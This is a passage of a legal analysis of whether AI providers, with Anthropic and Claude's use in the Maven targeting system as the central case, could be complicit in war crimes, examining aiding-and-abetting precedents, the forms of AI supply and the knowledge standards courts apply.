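Later rulings, collected in *Aiding and abetting* by the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor body, add that help can come before, during or after the crime, and from a different place. The distance between a provider's data centre and the place where the missile lands therefore does not by itself rule out liability. Whether the help had a substantial effect depends on the facts of each case. A failure to act can also count, at least for someone with a legal duty to act, and judges then ask whether acting would have made the crime substantially less likely.

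### The dispute over specific direction

For about a year, the Yugoslavia tribunal had a stricter test for liability that would have protected most suppliers. Momčilo Perišić had been chief of staff of the Yugoslav army. Coco and Gal's *Losing Direction* recounts that the trial judges convicted him of aiding the Bosnian Serb army's crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica by providing it with weapons and personnel. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in February 2013.

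IRMCT's *Specific direction* reproduces the appeal judges' reasoning. They held that help must be "specifically directed" to the crime, because this direction links the helper to it. The link is obvious when the helper is beside the perpetrator, but the prosecution must prove it separately when the helper is far away. General aid that the recipient could use lawfully or unlawfully will usually not be enough by itself. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing crimes, and Perišić's aid served both. The amount of aid and his knowledge of the crimes could be circumstantial evidence of direction, but only if no other reasonable inference remained. Judge Liu dissented, regarding large-scale aid of this kind as a prime example of what the law on aiding and abetting is meant to cover.

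In September 2013, by contrast, the Special Court for Sierra Leone found no requirement of specific direction in customary law. It upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supplied arms and other support to rebels in Sierra Leone. The judges thought the Yugoslavia tribunal had merely been following its own precedents, and that requiring help to have a substantial effect was already enough to distinguish guilty helpers from innocent ones. According to a summary in Just Security, the court did not treat every form of assistance to a warring party as criminal. It mattered that the rebels' strategy was to terrorize civilians, because this meant that supporting their war effort also assisted their crimes.

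The Yugoslavia tribunal dropped its specific direction requirement in January 2014, in *Šainović*, a case about the expulsion of Kosovo Albanians. The Appeals Chamber reviewed the post-war trials, national laws and international instruments such as the Rome Statute. It found that none of the post-war cases had treated specific direction as a distinct element and that national laws did not generally require it. With one judge dissenting, the chamber "unequivocally" rejected *Perišić* and returned to the *Furundžija* definition. In 2015 it applied this ruling in the case of two Serbian security officials, Stanišić and Simatović, and instructed any new trial chamber not to require specific direction.

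*Šainović* has the stronger argument on legal authority, but the worry behind *Perišić* was reasonable. Any large army may contain soldiers who commit crimes, and a rule that made every supplier of boots or fuel an accomplice would be absurd. After *Šainović*, protection for ordinary suppliers has to come from the requirement that help have a substantial effect on the crime, not just on the war. The two were nearly the same for Taylor's rebels, but they are very different for an air force that mostly hits military targets, so a prosecutor there has to show that the supplier's help reached the unlawful attacks.

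### Contribution at the International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute has two relevant provisions, and neither contains the word "substantial". Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who aids, abets or otherwise assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and expressly includes supplying the means to commit it. Article 25(3)(d) covers a person who contributes "in any other way" to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The *Furundžija* judges noted that this wording is less restrictive than an earlier UN draft code, which required direct and substantial assistance.

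The court has not settled whether Article 25(3)(c) requires a minimum level of help. In *Bemba et al.*, a case about bribed witnesses, the trial judges held in 2016 that it does not, though the help must have furthered, advanced or facilitated the offence. The defence raised the point on appeal, and Ventura (2020) criticises the appeal judgment for ignoring it.

Judges have read a minimum level of contribution into Article 25(3)(d). In *Mbarushimana* (2011), a pre-trial chamber reasoned that without a minimum, a group's landlord, grocer and even taxpayers could be guilty of its crimes. The trial judges in *Katanga* (2014) also required a significant contribution. Congo Planet (2014) reports their finding that Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, made one by helping the militia plan its attack on the village of Bogoro. They further required the contribution to bear on the crimes themselves,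 not just on the group's general activities, so a grocer who feeds a militia falls outside the rule.

The most recent ruling goes furthest. Human Rights Watch's *Central African Republic ICC Convicts Two Anti-Balaka Leaders* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the International Criminal Court convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, making them the first leaders of the Central African Republic's anti-balaka militias to be convicted there. Ngaïssona, who had financed the militias, supported their logistics and served as their political front man, received twelve years as an accessory.

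Heinze (2025), in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, reports that the judges required neither a causal link nor a minimum amount of help. They found that Ngaïssona's help had "a positive effect" on the crimes committed in an attack on the capital, Bangui, but said they did not legally have to decide whether it had any effect. His lawyers argued that some of the money was closer to humanitarian aid than to war funding and had no direct link to hostile acts. The judges rejected this argument, applying only the elements in the statute and no special rule for neutral help.

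Judge Kovács dissented in part, and Heinze shares the concern that such a reading could cover marginal help. Heinze favours a test proposed by the German scholar Kai Ambos, under which help counts only if it increases the risk of the crime. That test would suit AI suppliers, because an accuser would have to show that the model made the unlawful attack more likely, and a provider could argue that accurate translation makes mistaken attacks less likely.

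Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would extend accessory liability to the developers of decision-support systems. They compare software that helps others choose targets to Katanga, who armed and organised killers without doing the killing himself. But Katanga helped a group whose common plan included attacking civilians, whereas a targeting staff that bombs a school by mistake has no such plan. Article 25(3)(d) would apply to a developer only if the unit it supplied had criminal aims.

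The International Criminal Court probably requires a smaller contribution to the crime than the Yugoslavia tribunal did. An ordinary supplier's main protection there is the "purpose" requirement, which concerns the supplier's state of mind.

### Two poisons with ordinary uses

Zyklon B was a pesticide that armies and shipping companies used against lice and other vermin. The SS used it to murder people at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that distributed Zyklon B: the owner Bruno Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the gassing technician Joachim Drosihn. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were later hanged, and acquitted Drosihn.

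The firm sold insecticide to make a profit, and the charge was that the accused knew what the SS was doing with it. Nobody tried to prove that the firm wanted anyone dead. Drosihn was acquitted because of his position. The court's legal adviser said that he could not be guilty, whatever he knew, unless he could influence or prevent the deliveries. The same reasoning would distinguish an AI company's chief executive, who can end a contract, from an engineer who maintains the servers.

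The *Perišić* judges, who needed to reconcile the case with their own rule, pointed to evidence that the defendants had arranged to train SS units to kill people with the gas in confined spaces. If that evidence is correct, the firm provided much more than a standard product. The *Furundžija* judges relied on the case without mentioning the training, and treated supplying the gas as the assistance.

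Two years later an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted directors of IG Farben over the same gas. Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the company that controlled Zyklon B, and three Farben directors sat on its board. The judges accepted that Degesch had supplied the SS with large quantities of Zyklon B and that the SS had used it for mass murder. But crowded camps also needed insecticide, so large orders did not prove that the directors knew about the killing. The judges also did not find that the three had any persuasive influence on how Degesch was run. The directors were further from the deliveries than Tesch, and the evidence of what they knew was weaker.

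In the 1980s, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tons of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in textile dyeing that is also a main ingredient of mustard gas. He routed shipments through companies in several countries, and after 1984 he was Iraq's only supplier of the chemical. Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. A court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005 and sentenced him to fifteen years. An appeal court raised the sentence to seventeen years, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months in 2009 because the proceedings had lasted so long.

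A product's lawful uses do not protect its seller. Tesch and van Anraat both sold ordinary industrial chemicals, and both were convicted. A language model has a far larger share of harmless uses than thiodiglycol, but a court would look at what the particular customer did with it.

### Sugar, morphine, social media and guns

American courts have written more about ordinary sellers, but often in conspiracy cases, where the prosecution must prove that the seller joined an agreement to commit the crime. *United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers, and *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943) concerned a mail-order company that sold morphine to a country doctor. Both were conspiracy cases. A person can substantially help a crime without joining an agreement to commit it, so these cases do not set a threshold for aiding and abetting.

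These cases are still useful because they show which facts mattered to the judges. In *Falcone* the Supreme Court refused to treat sellers as conspirators when they knew at most that their customers ran illegal stills. The goods included sugar, which anyone can buy, and nothing about the sales showed that the sellers knew of a conspiracy, let alone joined it.

Direct Sales lost because the Court inferred that the company had gone beyond indifference to Dr Tate's illegal business and was actively cooperating with it. Morphine was legally restricted, and the government had told the company that an average doctor needed no more than about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The company sent Dr Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. It encouraged large orders with discounts, and the trade went on for years.

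In the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism statute for aiding and abetting the attack. Islamic State supporters had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and the platforms' algorithms had recommended their posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a defendant must have consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The platforms had treated Islamic State like any other user, and the family had not connected the platforms closely enough to the nightclub attack. The Court left room for a different result where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

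*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) ended the same way. Mexico claimed that American gun makers had aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers who supplied its drug cartels. The Court, again unanimous, noted that the makers sold mainly to wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the makers assisted. Knowing that some dealers break the law does not amount to helping them break it. Mexico also complained that some guns were designed to appeal to cartel members, but the Court replied that lawful buyers liked them too.

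A provider would cite both decisions, especially *Taamneh* if it sold an army the same service on the same terms as its other customers. But a language model writes a new summary for the planner who asks for one, while a social media platform mostly carries what its users have written. That makes it easier to connect the model's service with a particular attack, if the records survive. The comparison with gun makers is weaker still, because Mexico could not say which dealers were crooked, whereas a provider whose model runs in Maven knows which armed force is using it and broadly what for.

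### What turns ordinary trade into help

German lawyers have long argued about "neutral acts", everyday services that happen to assist a crime, such as a shopkeeper's sale of a screwdriver to a burglar. Germany's Federal Court of Justice holds that if the seller knows the buyer wants the item only for a crime, the sale loses its everyday character and becomes aid. If the seller merely thinks a crime is possible, the sale generally does not count as aid, unless the risk is so high that he is in effect supporting someone clearly intent on crime. Armies that fight mostly lawful battles do not want their supplies only for crimes, so the rule favours their suppliers.

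Five facts recur in the decisions, though no court has made a fixed test of them.

- Tailoring. Training SS men to use a pesticide on people is tailored help, meaning help adapted to a particular user's task. An algorithm that treats every account alike is not.
- Quantity. An order far beyond any lawful need points to an unlawful one, as with the morphine. It proves much less where the lawful need is also large, as the Farben judges thought it was for insecticide.
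- Continuing service. A seller who restocks a customer for years can learn what the goods are for and can stop. The platforms in *Taamneh* also gave a continuing service, and won, so this fact needs company.
- A link to the particular crime. The *Perišić* judges recalled an earlier case in which six months had passed between a man's unloading of weapons and an attack, which made it less likely that those weapons were meant for it.
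- Departure from normal terms. Special discounts, hidden shipping routes or a waived safety rule suggest that the seller was serving the customer's purpose as well as selling to him.

Much of this is evidence of what the seller knew. Six thousand tablets a month would have had the same effect on addicts if the company had honestly believed that Dr Tate ran a large hospital. Only the link to the crime and, to some extent, tailoring bear directly on how much the help contributed. So a provider that sells an entirely standard model can still contribute substantially to a crime, at least under the *Furundžija* definition, and would have to defend itself by arguing that it lacked the required knowledge.

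### The five forms of AI supply

The table applies these facts to the ways armed forces obtain models. "Aid" in the last column means only that the contribution would probably be large enough. For the provider to be complicit, the strike must also have been unlawful, and the provider must have had the required knowledge.

| Form of supply | Tailored to targeting? | Continuing service? | Link to a particular strike | Likely result |
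|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Downloadable weights | No | No | Only the army's own records could show it | Ordinary trade |
| (B) Commercial account | No | Yes, on common terms | The seller's logs might show it | Ordinary trade, unless the seller gives special help |
| (C) Standard model in an integrator's system | By the integrator | Usually | The integrator's or army's logs might show it | Depends on what the model did for that strike |
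| (D) Customised version | For a class of users, perhaps for the task | Yes | Logs, together with a record of the changes | Aid if the changes helped with the unlawful attack |
| (E) Provider's engineers tuning the workflow | Yes | Yes, in person | Often direct | Aid to unlawful strikes that the tuned workflow helped to produce |

A provider that releases downloadable weights (A) does the same thing for an army as for a student who downloads the model. The army's later use may be important to an attack, and the time between release and attack does not by itself rule out complicity. But ChatBIT's developers adapted Llama themselves, against Meta's terms. The result would change if the provider helped an army retrain the model for targeting.

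An ordinary account (B) gives the army new help with every query. The Israeli military came to rely heavily on Microsoft and OpenAI products, but an army at war also has a lot of lawful translation to do. Quantity alone therefore proves little, as with the insecticide. The case would move towards tailored help if engineers helped the customer connect the service to a target database, or if the seller lifted a usage limit for that purpose.

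When an integrator builds a standard model into its system (C), the provider supplies the model and the integrator tailors it by writing the instructions and connecting the data. The integrator is therefore closer to the attack, but the provider can still be complicit, because several people can each contribute substantially to one crime.

Customisation (D) covers very different changes. A provider might change a model so that it no longer refuses to read documents marked secret, which makes it better suited to intelligence work generally. Or it might retrain the model to rank people for attack, which makes it suited to killing them. Only the second change clearly brings the provider closer to the crime, although the first does bring it closer to the customer.

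If the attacks are unlawful, engineers who tune a targeting workflow (E) are in much the same position as the trainers in the Zyklon B case, because they know the task and shape the output. But their work must still contribute to the unlawful attack itself. An engineer who improves the format of damage reports, for example, contributes little or nothing to an attack on a clinic that the army carries out using another part of the system.

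### A standard model that only summarises

The hardest case is a model that the provider has not adapted and that only summarises text within the targeting system. Planners use it to turn forty reports about a site into one paragraph.

Suppose a commander wants to kill an enemy politician who is a patient in a working hospital, and knows that the building has no military use. He asks a general-purpose model for a summary, which correctly gives the politician's ward and the times when his guards are away, and he uses it to plan a missile strike. The strike is a war crime, and the summary made it considerably easier. The model's contribution is no smaller because it could also have summarised insurance claims. The help is probably substantial under *Furundžija*, but it would almost certainly not have been enough under *Perišić*. An American court following *Taamneh* might also reject the claim,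 because the provider had done nothing special for this attack.

Now suppose the commander is honest, but the summary leaves out the one report that describes a supposed barracks as a school. The omission could matter a great deal, since an accurate summary might have stopped the attack. But an honest mistake of this kind is not a war crime under the Rome Statute, so there is no crime for the provider to aid. It is therefore hard to base a criminal case on the model's own mistakes, because the more they mislead the commander, the less likely he is to be guilty.

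A third possibility is that the model accurately repeats an out-of-date record, as some part of Maven may have done before the Minab strike. The summary saved time, but it probably had little effect on the choice of target, because the planner would have read the same error in the original file.

The time that software saves may itself be the contribution. If it lets a staff prepare a thousand targets in a day, people may approve sites without the checks they would have made at a slower pace. Bechrakis similarly argues in *Code of War* that AI systems shape the conditions in which commanders decide, and that courts should consider design choices made long before an attack. She accepts that nobody developed the law of aiding and abetting with such systems in mind, but thinks courts can apply it to them.

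This is plausible but difficult to prove for a particular strike. A prosecutor would need evidence that the model made the pace possible and that the staff would otherwise have caught the problem. At Minab, the cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team are a competing explanation, because a list produced more slowly might also have gone unchecked. General help in speeding up a war looks more like the aid in *Perišić* than like Klingelhoefer's lists, unless evidence connects it to particular unlawful attacks.

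### Why the Red Cross test gives different answers

The law on when civilians lose their protection from attack is easy to confuse with the law on complicity, and both depend partly on how closely a civilian's work is connected with an attack. Civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, set out the test in the Red Cross's 2009 guidance. The civilian's act must be likely to cause sufficient harm, be designed to support one side against another, and cause the harm directly.

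Direct causation normally means that the harm follows in "one causal step". An act can also qualify if it is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that causes the harm. In a drone strike, the person who marks the target and the specialist who controls the aircraft both take a direct part, even though someone else fires. So does a lookout at an ambush, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Designing or manufacturing weapons does not count, even if the weapons are indispensable.

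A provider cannot escape complicity by showing that its engineers took no direct part in hostilities. The direct-participation test determines whom an enemy may lawfully shoot, so it has to be narrow, or every factory worker would be a target. Complicity is about who shares responsibility for a wrong. Tesch was found guilty even though his pesticide sales were several steps removed from the gas chambers.

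A person can also take a direct part in hostilities without being complicit in a violation. Suppose an engineer from an AI company sits with a targeting team and adjusts its target ranking during an attack on a column of tanks. She may be taking a direct part in hostilities, and if she is, the enemy may lawfully attack her while she does so. But if the strike on the tanks is lawful, she is not complicit, because there is no violation to assist.

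## What the provider must know

Bruno Tesch sold an ordinary pesticide, and the case against him depended on whether he knew how the SS was using it. Similarly, a provider whose model contributes to an unlawful strike is complicit only if it meets the knowledge threshold, which is what a helper must know about the wrongful act and the effect of the help. Courts have set this threshold at very different levels.

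### Six states of mind

Suppose a commander deliberately bombs clinics that he knows are treating patients, and his staff prepare the target files with a provider's model. The strikes are war crimes, and the model's help is substantial. The provider's chief executive keeps supplying the service. Her state of mind could be any of the following, starting with the hardest to prove.

- Purpose: she wants the model to help destroy the clinics.
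- Knowledge: she has no wish to see clinics destroyed, but she is practically certain that the staff are using the model to attack them, because an engineer has shown her the files.
- Awareness of a probable crime: she thinks the unit will probably commit a crime of this kind with the model's help, but does not know where or when.
- Wilful blindness: she believes the unit is probably bombing clinics, and refuses an offer to see the usage records so that she never finds out for certain.
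- Recklessness: she sees a serious risk that the unit is bombing clinics and carries on without good reason. Many European legal systems use a neighbouring concept, dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees the crime as a real possibility and accepts it as the price of going ahead.
- Negligence: the risk never occurs to her, although a reasonable person in her job would have noticed it.

The order is only approximate, because courts that recognise wilful blindness treat it as a substitute for knowledge. Purpose also differs from motive. A provider that earned a bonus for every clinic destroyed would want the clinics destroyed, even if its only motive were money.

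### What the courts require

The UN Security Council's temporary tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, usually called the ad hoc tribunals, both required knowledge to convict someone of assisting a crime. The *Furundžija* judges held that a helper must know that his acts assist the crime, but need not share the perpetrator's wish to commit it. He also need not know exactly which crime will be committed. If he is aware that one of several crimes will probably be committed, and one of them is, he can be guilty of assisting it.

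The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied a similar standard to Charles Taylor, under which it was enough that he was aware of a substantial likelihood that his help would assist crimes. As president of Liberia, he received daily security briefings that included press reports on Sierra Leone, so he could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the rebels' atrocities.

Other courts have ruled that knowledge is not enough. In 1949 an American tribunal at Nuremberg judged Karl Rasche of Dresdner Bank, which had lent money to SS enterprises that used slave labour. The judges compared the bank to a seller of raw materials and refused to treat the loans as a crime, even if the lender knew how the borrower would use the money. They convicted Rasche on other charges. In *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy* (2009), an American appeals court required proof of purpose. People from southern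 Sudan had sued a Canadian oil company over attacks by the Sudanese military, which used airstrips that the company's consortium had upgraded. The court ruled against them because the evidence did not show that the company had wanted the attacks.

The Rome Statute also has a purpose standard, but lawyers disagree about what it means. Article 25(3)(c) covers someone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The wording resembles that of the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes that defines purpose as a person's conscious object. On the strictest reading, the helper must want the crime to happen. A chief executive who sells for the revenue and regrets that clinics were bombed would be innocent on that reading, however much she knew.

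On a second reading, the word "purpose" applies only to the act of helping. The trial judges in *Bemba et al.* took roughly this view in 2016. They held that the helper must aim to facilitate the offence, and that knowing the help will assist it is not enough. However, the helper need only be aware that the offence itself will occur in the ordinary course of events. On this reading, a chief executive who intends her model to help a unit's strikes succeed, and knows that the strikes are on clinics, could be guilty even if she would have preferred other targets.

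On the loosest reading, judges may infer purpose from help that a person knowingly continues to give. This is reasonable as a point about evidence, since someone who sees the results of her help and keeps giving it will struggle to persuade a court that she did not intend to help. But if knowledge always proved purpose, the purpose requirement would add nothing to the statute. The *Bemba* reading fits the statute's words best, because they refer to the purpose of facilitating.

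Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to a group's crime, is easier to satisfy. The contribution must be intentional, and the helper must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". A supplier can therefore be guilty without wanting a crime committed, if a group has a criminal purpose and the supplier knows of it.

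In 2007, at an early stage of the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's judges allowed for dolus eventualis under Article 30, the default rule of intent and knowledge. Another chamber rejected it in 2009, and in 2014 the appeal judges in Lubanga's case required virtual certainty that the result would follow.

National courts may require less knowledge. Under Dutch law, a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a crime can be guilty of complicity in it. The judges in Frans van Anraat's appeal did not need that rule, because they found he was well aware that Iraq would use the mustard gas. They still acquitted him of complicity in genocide because they could not establish that he knew the Iraqi leadership intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. A supplier's knowledge must therefore relate to the particular crime it is accused of assisting.

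### Knowledge of what?

To be complicit under a knowledge standard, a provider must know that an army uses its model in targeting, that the army commits crimes, and that the model helps with those crimes. A provider can know either of the first two facts without knowing the others. The public evidence about Anthropic is very different on each of the three.

Anthropic knew that the US military used Claude in operations. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic said in its reply that it had supported "American warfighters" since June 2024. Scientific American reports that Claude became available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to the "secret" level. On 5 March 2026, less than a week into the campaign against Iran, Anthropic again listed operational planning among the uses it was proud of.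 That term is broader than targeting, but press reports had by then begun to describe Claude's place in Maven.

Anthropic had warnings that the user might be committing crimes. Four organisations told a court on 13 March that Claude was already helping the Pentagon to commit war crimes in Iran, according to Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026). They made the allegation in Anthropic's own lawsuit, so the company's lawyers almost certainly read it. Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights and Tech Organizations Amicus Brief Anthropic v. DOW* (2026) cites an Amnesty International statement from 7 April on President Trump's threats of "large-scale civilian devastation" in Iran. A leader's public threats are better evidence of what his forces intend than a single strike that may have been a mistake, though forces do not always carry out such threats. The UN mission's finding on Minab followed in September.

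None of this shows that Anthropic knew Claude was helping with a crime. An allegation in a court brief gives a company reason to investigate, but the company may reasonably doubt it.

Knowledge can also be general, meaning the provider knows that a customer commits some crimes, or specific, meaning it knows that a particular service is helping with a particular crime. If general knowledge were enough, anyone who supplied a large army would be complicit in something, since every long war includes some crimes. Requiring complete specific knowledge would limit guilt to suppliers who knew the exact place and time of the crime. The ad hoc tribunals' standard is between these two, and it suits AI supply well. The provider should have to know what kind of crime is likely, roughly which part of the force is committing it, and how the model helps, but not which target is next.

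Error rates complicate the question of what a provider must know. Lavender is the Israeli military's system for listing suspected Hamas members. Scharf and Bazzy report that the military adopted it widely once its accuracy in identifying members reached 90 per cent. If the errors were spread evenly, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people wrongly marked as members. The developers could be practically certain of this without knowing which people were wrongly marked.

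But knowing that a system makes mistakes is different from knowing that its users commit crimes. An officer who sincerely believes that each person on the list is a fighter does not intend to attack civilians. A prosecutor could reply that if a commander knows the error rate and approves the whole list, he knows that he is ordering attacks on civilians. This argument has some force if the commander also forbids any further checks. But courts usually judge attacks one at a time. The developer would also have to know both how often the list was wrong and how the commander was using it.

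### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company knows things only through its staff, and in a large company different employees may know different relevant facts. Suppose three employees of a provider each learn something and don't tell the others. A test engineer finds that the model often leaves the word "clinic" out of summaries. A second engineer, who has a security clearance, learns that one military unit has noticed this fault and uses the summaries to get its lawyers to approve attacks on clinics. A policy director reads a newspaper report that the unit is bombing clinics on purpose.

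English courts traditionally looked for a company's "directing mind", usually its board and most senior managers. In *Tesco v. Nattrass* (1971) the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket was too junior to qualify. Under this approach the provider would probably know only what the policy director knew, and perhaps not even that. The approach therefore favours companies whose senior managers are not told about problems.

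American courts generally attribute to a company what any employee learns within the scope of the job, so what the second engineer knew would count as the provider's knowledge even if no executive had heard of it. This rule is stricter for providers, but it still requires one person to know enough.

Some American judges have gone further by combining what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash with several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The appeals court let the jury combine the knowledge of different employees, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing its work into small parts. In 2010 another appeals court rejected this approach in a fraud case against the government contractor SAIC, because the approach could treat a company as knowing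 something that nobody in it had understood.

The SAIC court's caution seems right for a serious wrong like complicity in killing. If three employees each know one fact that is innocent on its own, their combined knowledge does not give the company a guilty mind. But if managers kept the three apart so that nobody could put the facts together, the managers themselves would be wilfully blind. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so a prosecutor there would have to prove that one person knew enough.

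Classified work makes it more likely that knowledge will be scattered among a provider's employees. An engineer with a clearance may see what a military unit does with the model but be forbidden by law to tell a chief executive who has no clearance. The chief executive can then truthfully say she does not know, even though American courts might hold that the company does.

### Amodei's statement

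In June 2026 Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei about the Minab strike. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), he called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic does not have access and does not know exactly how the military used its models. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and he thought the company's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here".

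The Next Web slightly overstates its objection that Amodei cannot know whether the military obeyed the principle if he does not know how it used the model. He could have learned from the Pentagon's rules or from officials that a human approves every strike, without learning what Claude did beforehand. But he would then be relying on the customer's word, and his "I think" suggests that he was.

The principle also does little to answer a charge of complicity. An accomplice by definition helps someone else who makes the decision, so one would expect a case of complicity to involve a human decision-maker. The principle matters more to the worry that a machine might select and attack people with nobody in control. Even there, human approval may provide little control. Around the same time, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned at a Stanford workshop that putting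 Claude into Maven could dilute human judgment. "You may have a thousand targets," he said, "but are they the right targets?"

Amodei appears to be genuinely unaware of what Claude did in particular operations. But he knew that the military used Claude in its operations, a fact the company had advertised.

After the strike, Anthropic could not look up the answer on a classified network. But it could have foreseen this lack of access in 2024, when it agreed to supply such networks, and it could have asked then for a promise of information after serious incidents. The public record does not show whether it asked. A company that accepts in advance that it will never learn about civilian deaths has a weaker excuse for its ignorance than one that tried to get this information and failed.

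Wilful blindness is a much graver accusation. The leading American test comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought a fryer made by SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness has two parts:

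1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court treated Pentalpha's silence towards its own lawyer as strong evidence of deliberate avoidance. It also rejected a lower court's test, which required only deliberate disregard of a known risk, because that standard was too close to recklessness.

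The first part of the test depends on which fact Anthropic is supposed to have suspected. For Minab, the fact would be that Claude helped with an unlawful strike. Maven contained other software that could have put the school on the list, so Amodei might have thought Claude's involvement possible without thinking it highly probable. It is far more probable that Claude helped with some strike that breached humanitarian law over the whole campaign. But many such breaches would be failures to take precautions, in which nobody committed a crime that an accomplice could assist.

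The second part of the *Global-Tech* test is deliberately avoiding the truth, and no public evidence suggests that Anthropic did so. Failing to ask is usually not enough to meet this part. Instructing cleared staff not to report civilian deaths would be enough, as would refusing a briefing that the Pentagon had offered.

Secrecy is a good reply here, because the Pentagon, not Anthropic, decides who may see its targeting records. But while secrecy explains why Amodei cannot describe the operation, it doesn't explain why he could not have a cleared employee ask whether Claude was involved. Anthropic may have asked and received no answer, especially as it was suing the Pentagon at the time. Proof of an unanswered request would almost rule out wilful blindness. If a company had chosen secrecy so that it could deny knowledge later, that choice could count as a deliberate action, though the more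 obvious explanation in Anthropic's case is that its customer works on classified networks.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's ignorance was partly excusable and did not amount to wilful blindness about Minab. It became harder to excuse with each credible warning that arrived while the service continued. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. By September the Pentagon said it had stopped using them altogether, so Anthropic had little or no opportunity to keep supplying Maven after the UN mission's finding.

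### What the securities filing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its material risks, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements, so its filings are good evidence of what it knew at the time. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November and lists Amodei as chief executive and director.

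*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the October version of the S-1, in which about 94 of roughly 300 pages concern risks. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. These warnings about commercial risks confirm that Anthropic knew who its customer was and what they had disagreed about, which nobody disputes.

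Anthropic warned that advanced AI could be dangerous if people misuse or weaponise it. Such a broad warning shows that Anthropic knew some customer might do harm, but not that it knew what a particular air force was doing with Claude. The warning by itself would therefore not establish even recklessness about a strike.

Nolan reports a warning that Anthropic could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude. The warning concerns the company's own coding and research, which Claude increasingly does, so it is not an admission that Anthropic cannot see what armed forces do with its models. Amodei, however, has separately said much the same about military use.

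### Scharf and Bazzy's proposal

Most developers of decision-support software will never know that a particular user intends a crime. Scharf and Bazzy think courts can hold some of them responsible anyway. They reject strict liability, which would punish people without any fault, and rely instead on the *Katanga* judgment. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The court convicted Katanga as an accessory because he knowingly contributed to the attack on Bogoro, aware that the crimes were likely.
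2. Some developers know that their systems carry a substantial risk of unlawful harm, and supply them anyway.
3. Going ahead in the face of a known risk is closer to dolus eventualis than to a direct intention to kill.
4. Courts should therefore treat such developers as accessories, and the software as a "digital co-perpetrator".

The proposal is attractive because requiring detailed knowledge for guilt gives engineers a reason not to investigate how the system fails. Scharf and Bazzy want to remove that incentive. They also point out that software teams often understand only their own part of a large system. They prefer adapting existing rules to negotiating a new treaty, which governments are unlikely to agree on.

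Article 25(3)(d)(ii) of the Rome Statute requires knowledge of the group's intention to commit the crime. The judges found that Katanga knew the militia meant to attack the civilians of Bogoro. They considered each charge separately, and acquitted him of rape and sexual slavery because the evidence did not show that these crimes were part of the militia's common purpose. The developer of a targeting system may know that it will sometimes mark a school as a barracks. But knowing about this defect is different from knowing that a group intends to commit a crime, because the defect can kill people without anyone having a criminal intention.

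Calling the software a co-perpetrator does not fill the gap, because Article 25(3)(d) refers to a group of persons, and Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that AI cannot form intent.

The proposal also broadens, from people who knowingly contribute to a high-risk system to those who "knew or should have known" that they were enabling one that bypassed legal safeguards. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. The authors criticise other scholars for relying on an extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which covers crimes that were merely foreseeable, and note that the Rome Statute does not include it. The same criticism applies to holding accomplices liable because they should have known.

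The statute does make military commanders liable for negligence. Scharf and Bazzy separately argue that developers are in effect commanders of "digital subordinates" and should answer for them as commanders do. But Article 28 concerns crimes by human forces under a commander's effective control, and an AI company does not control the analysts who use its product. Civilian superiors are also liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, which is a higher standard than negligence.

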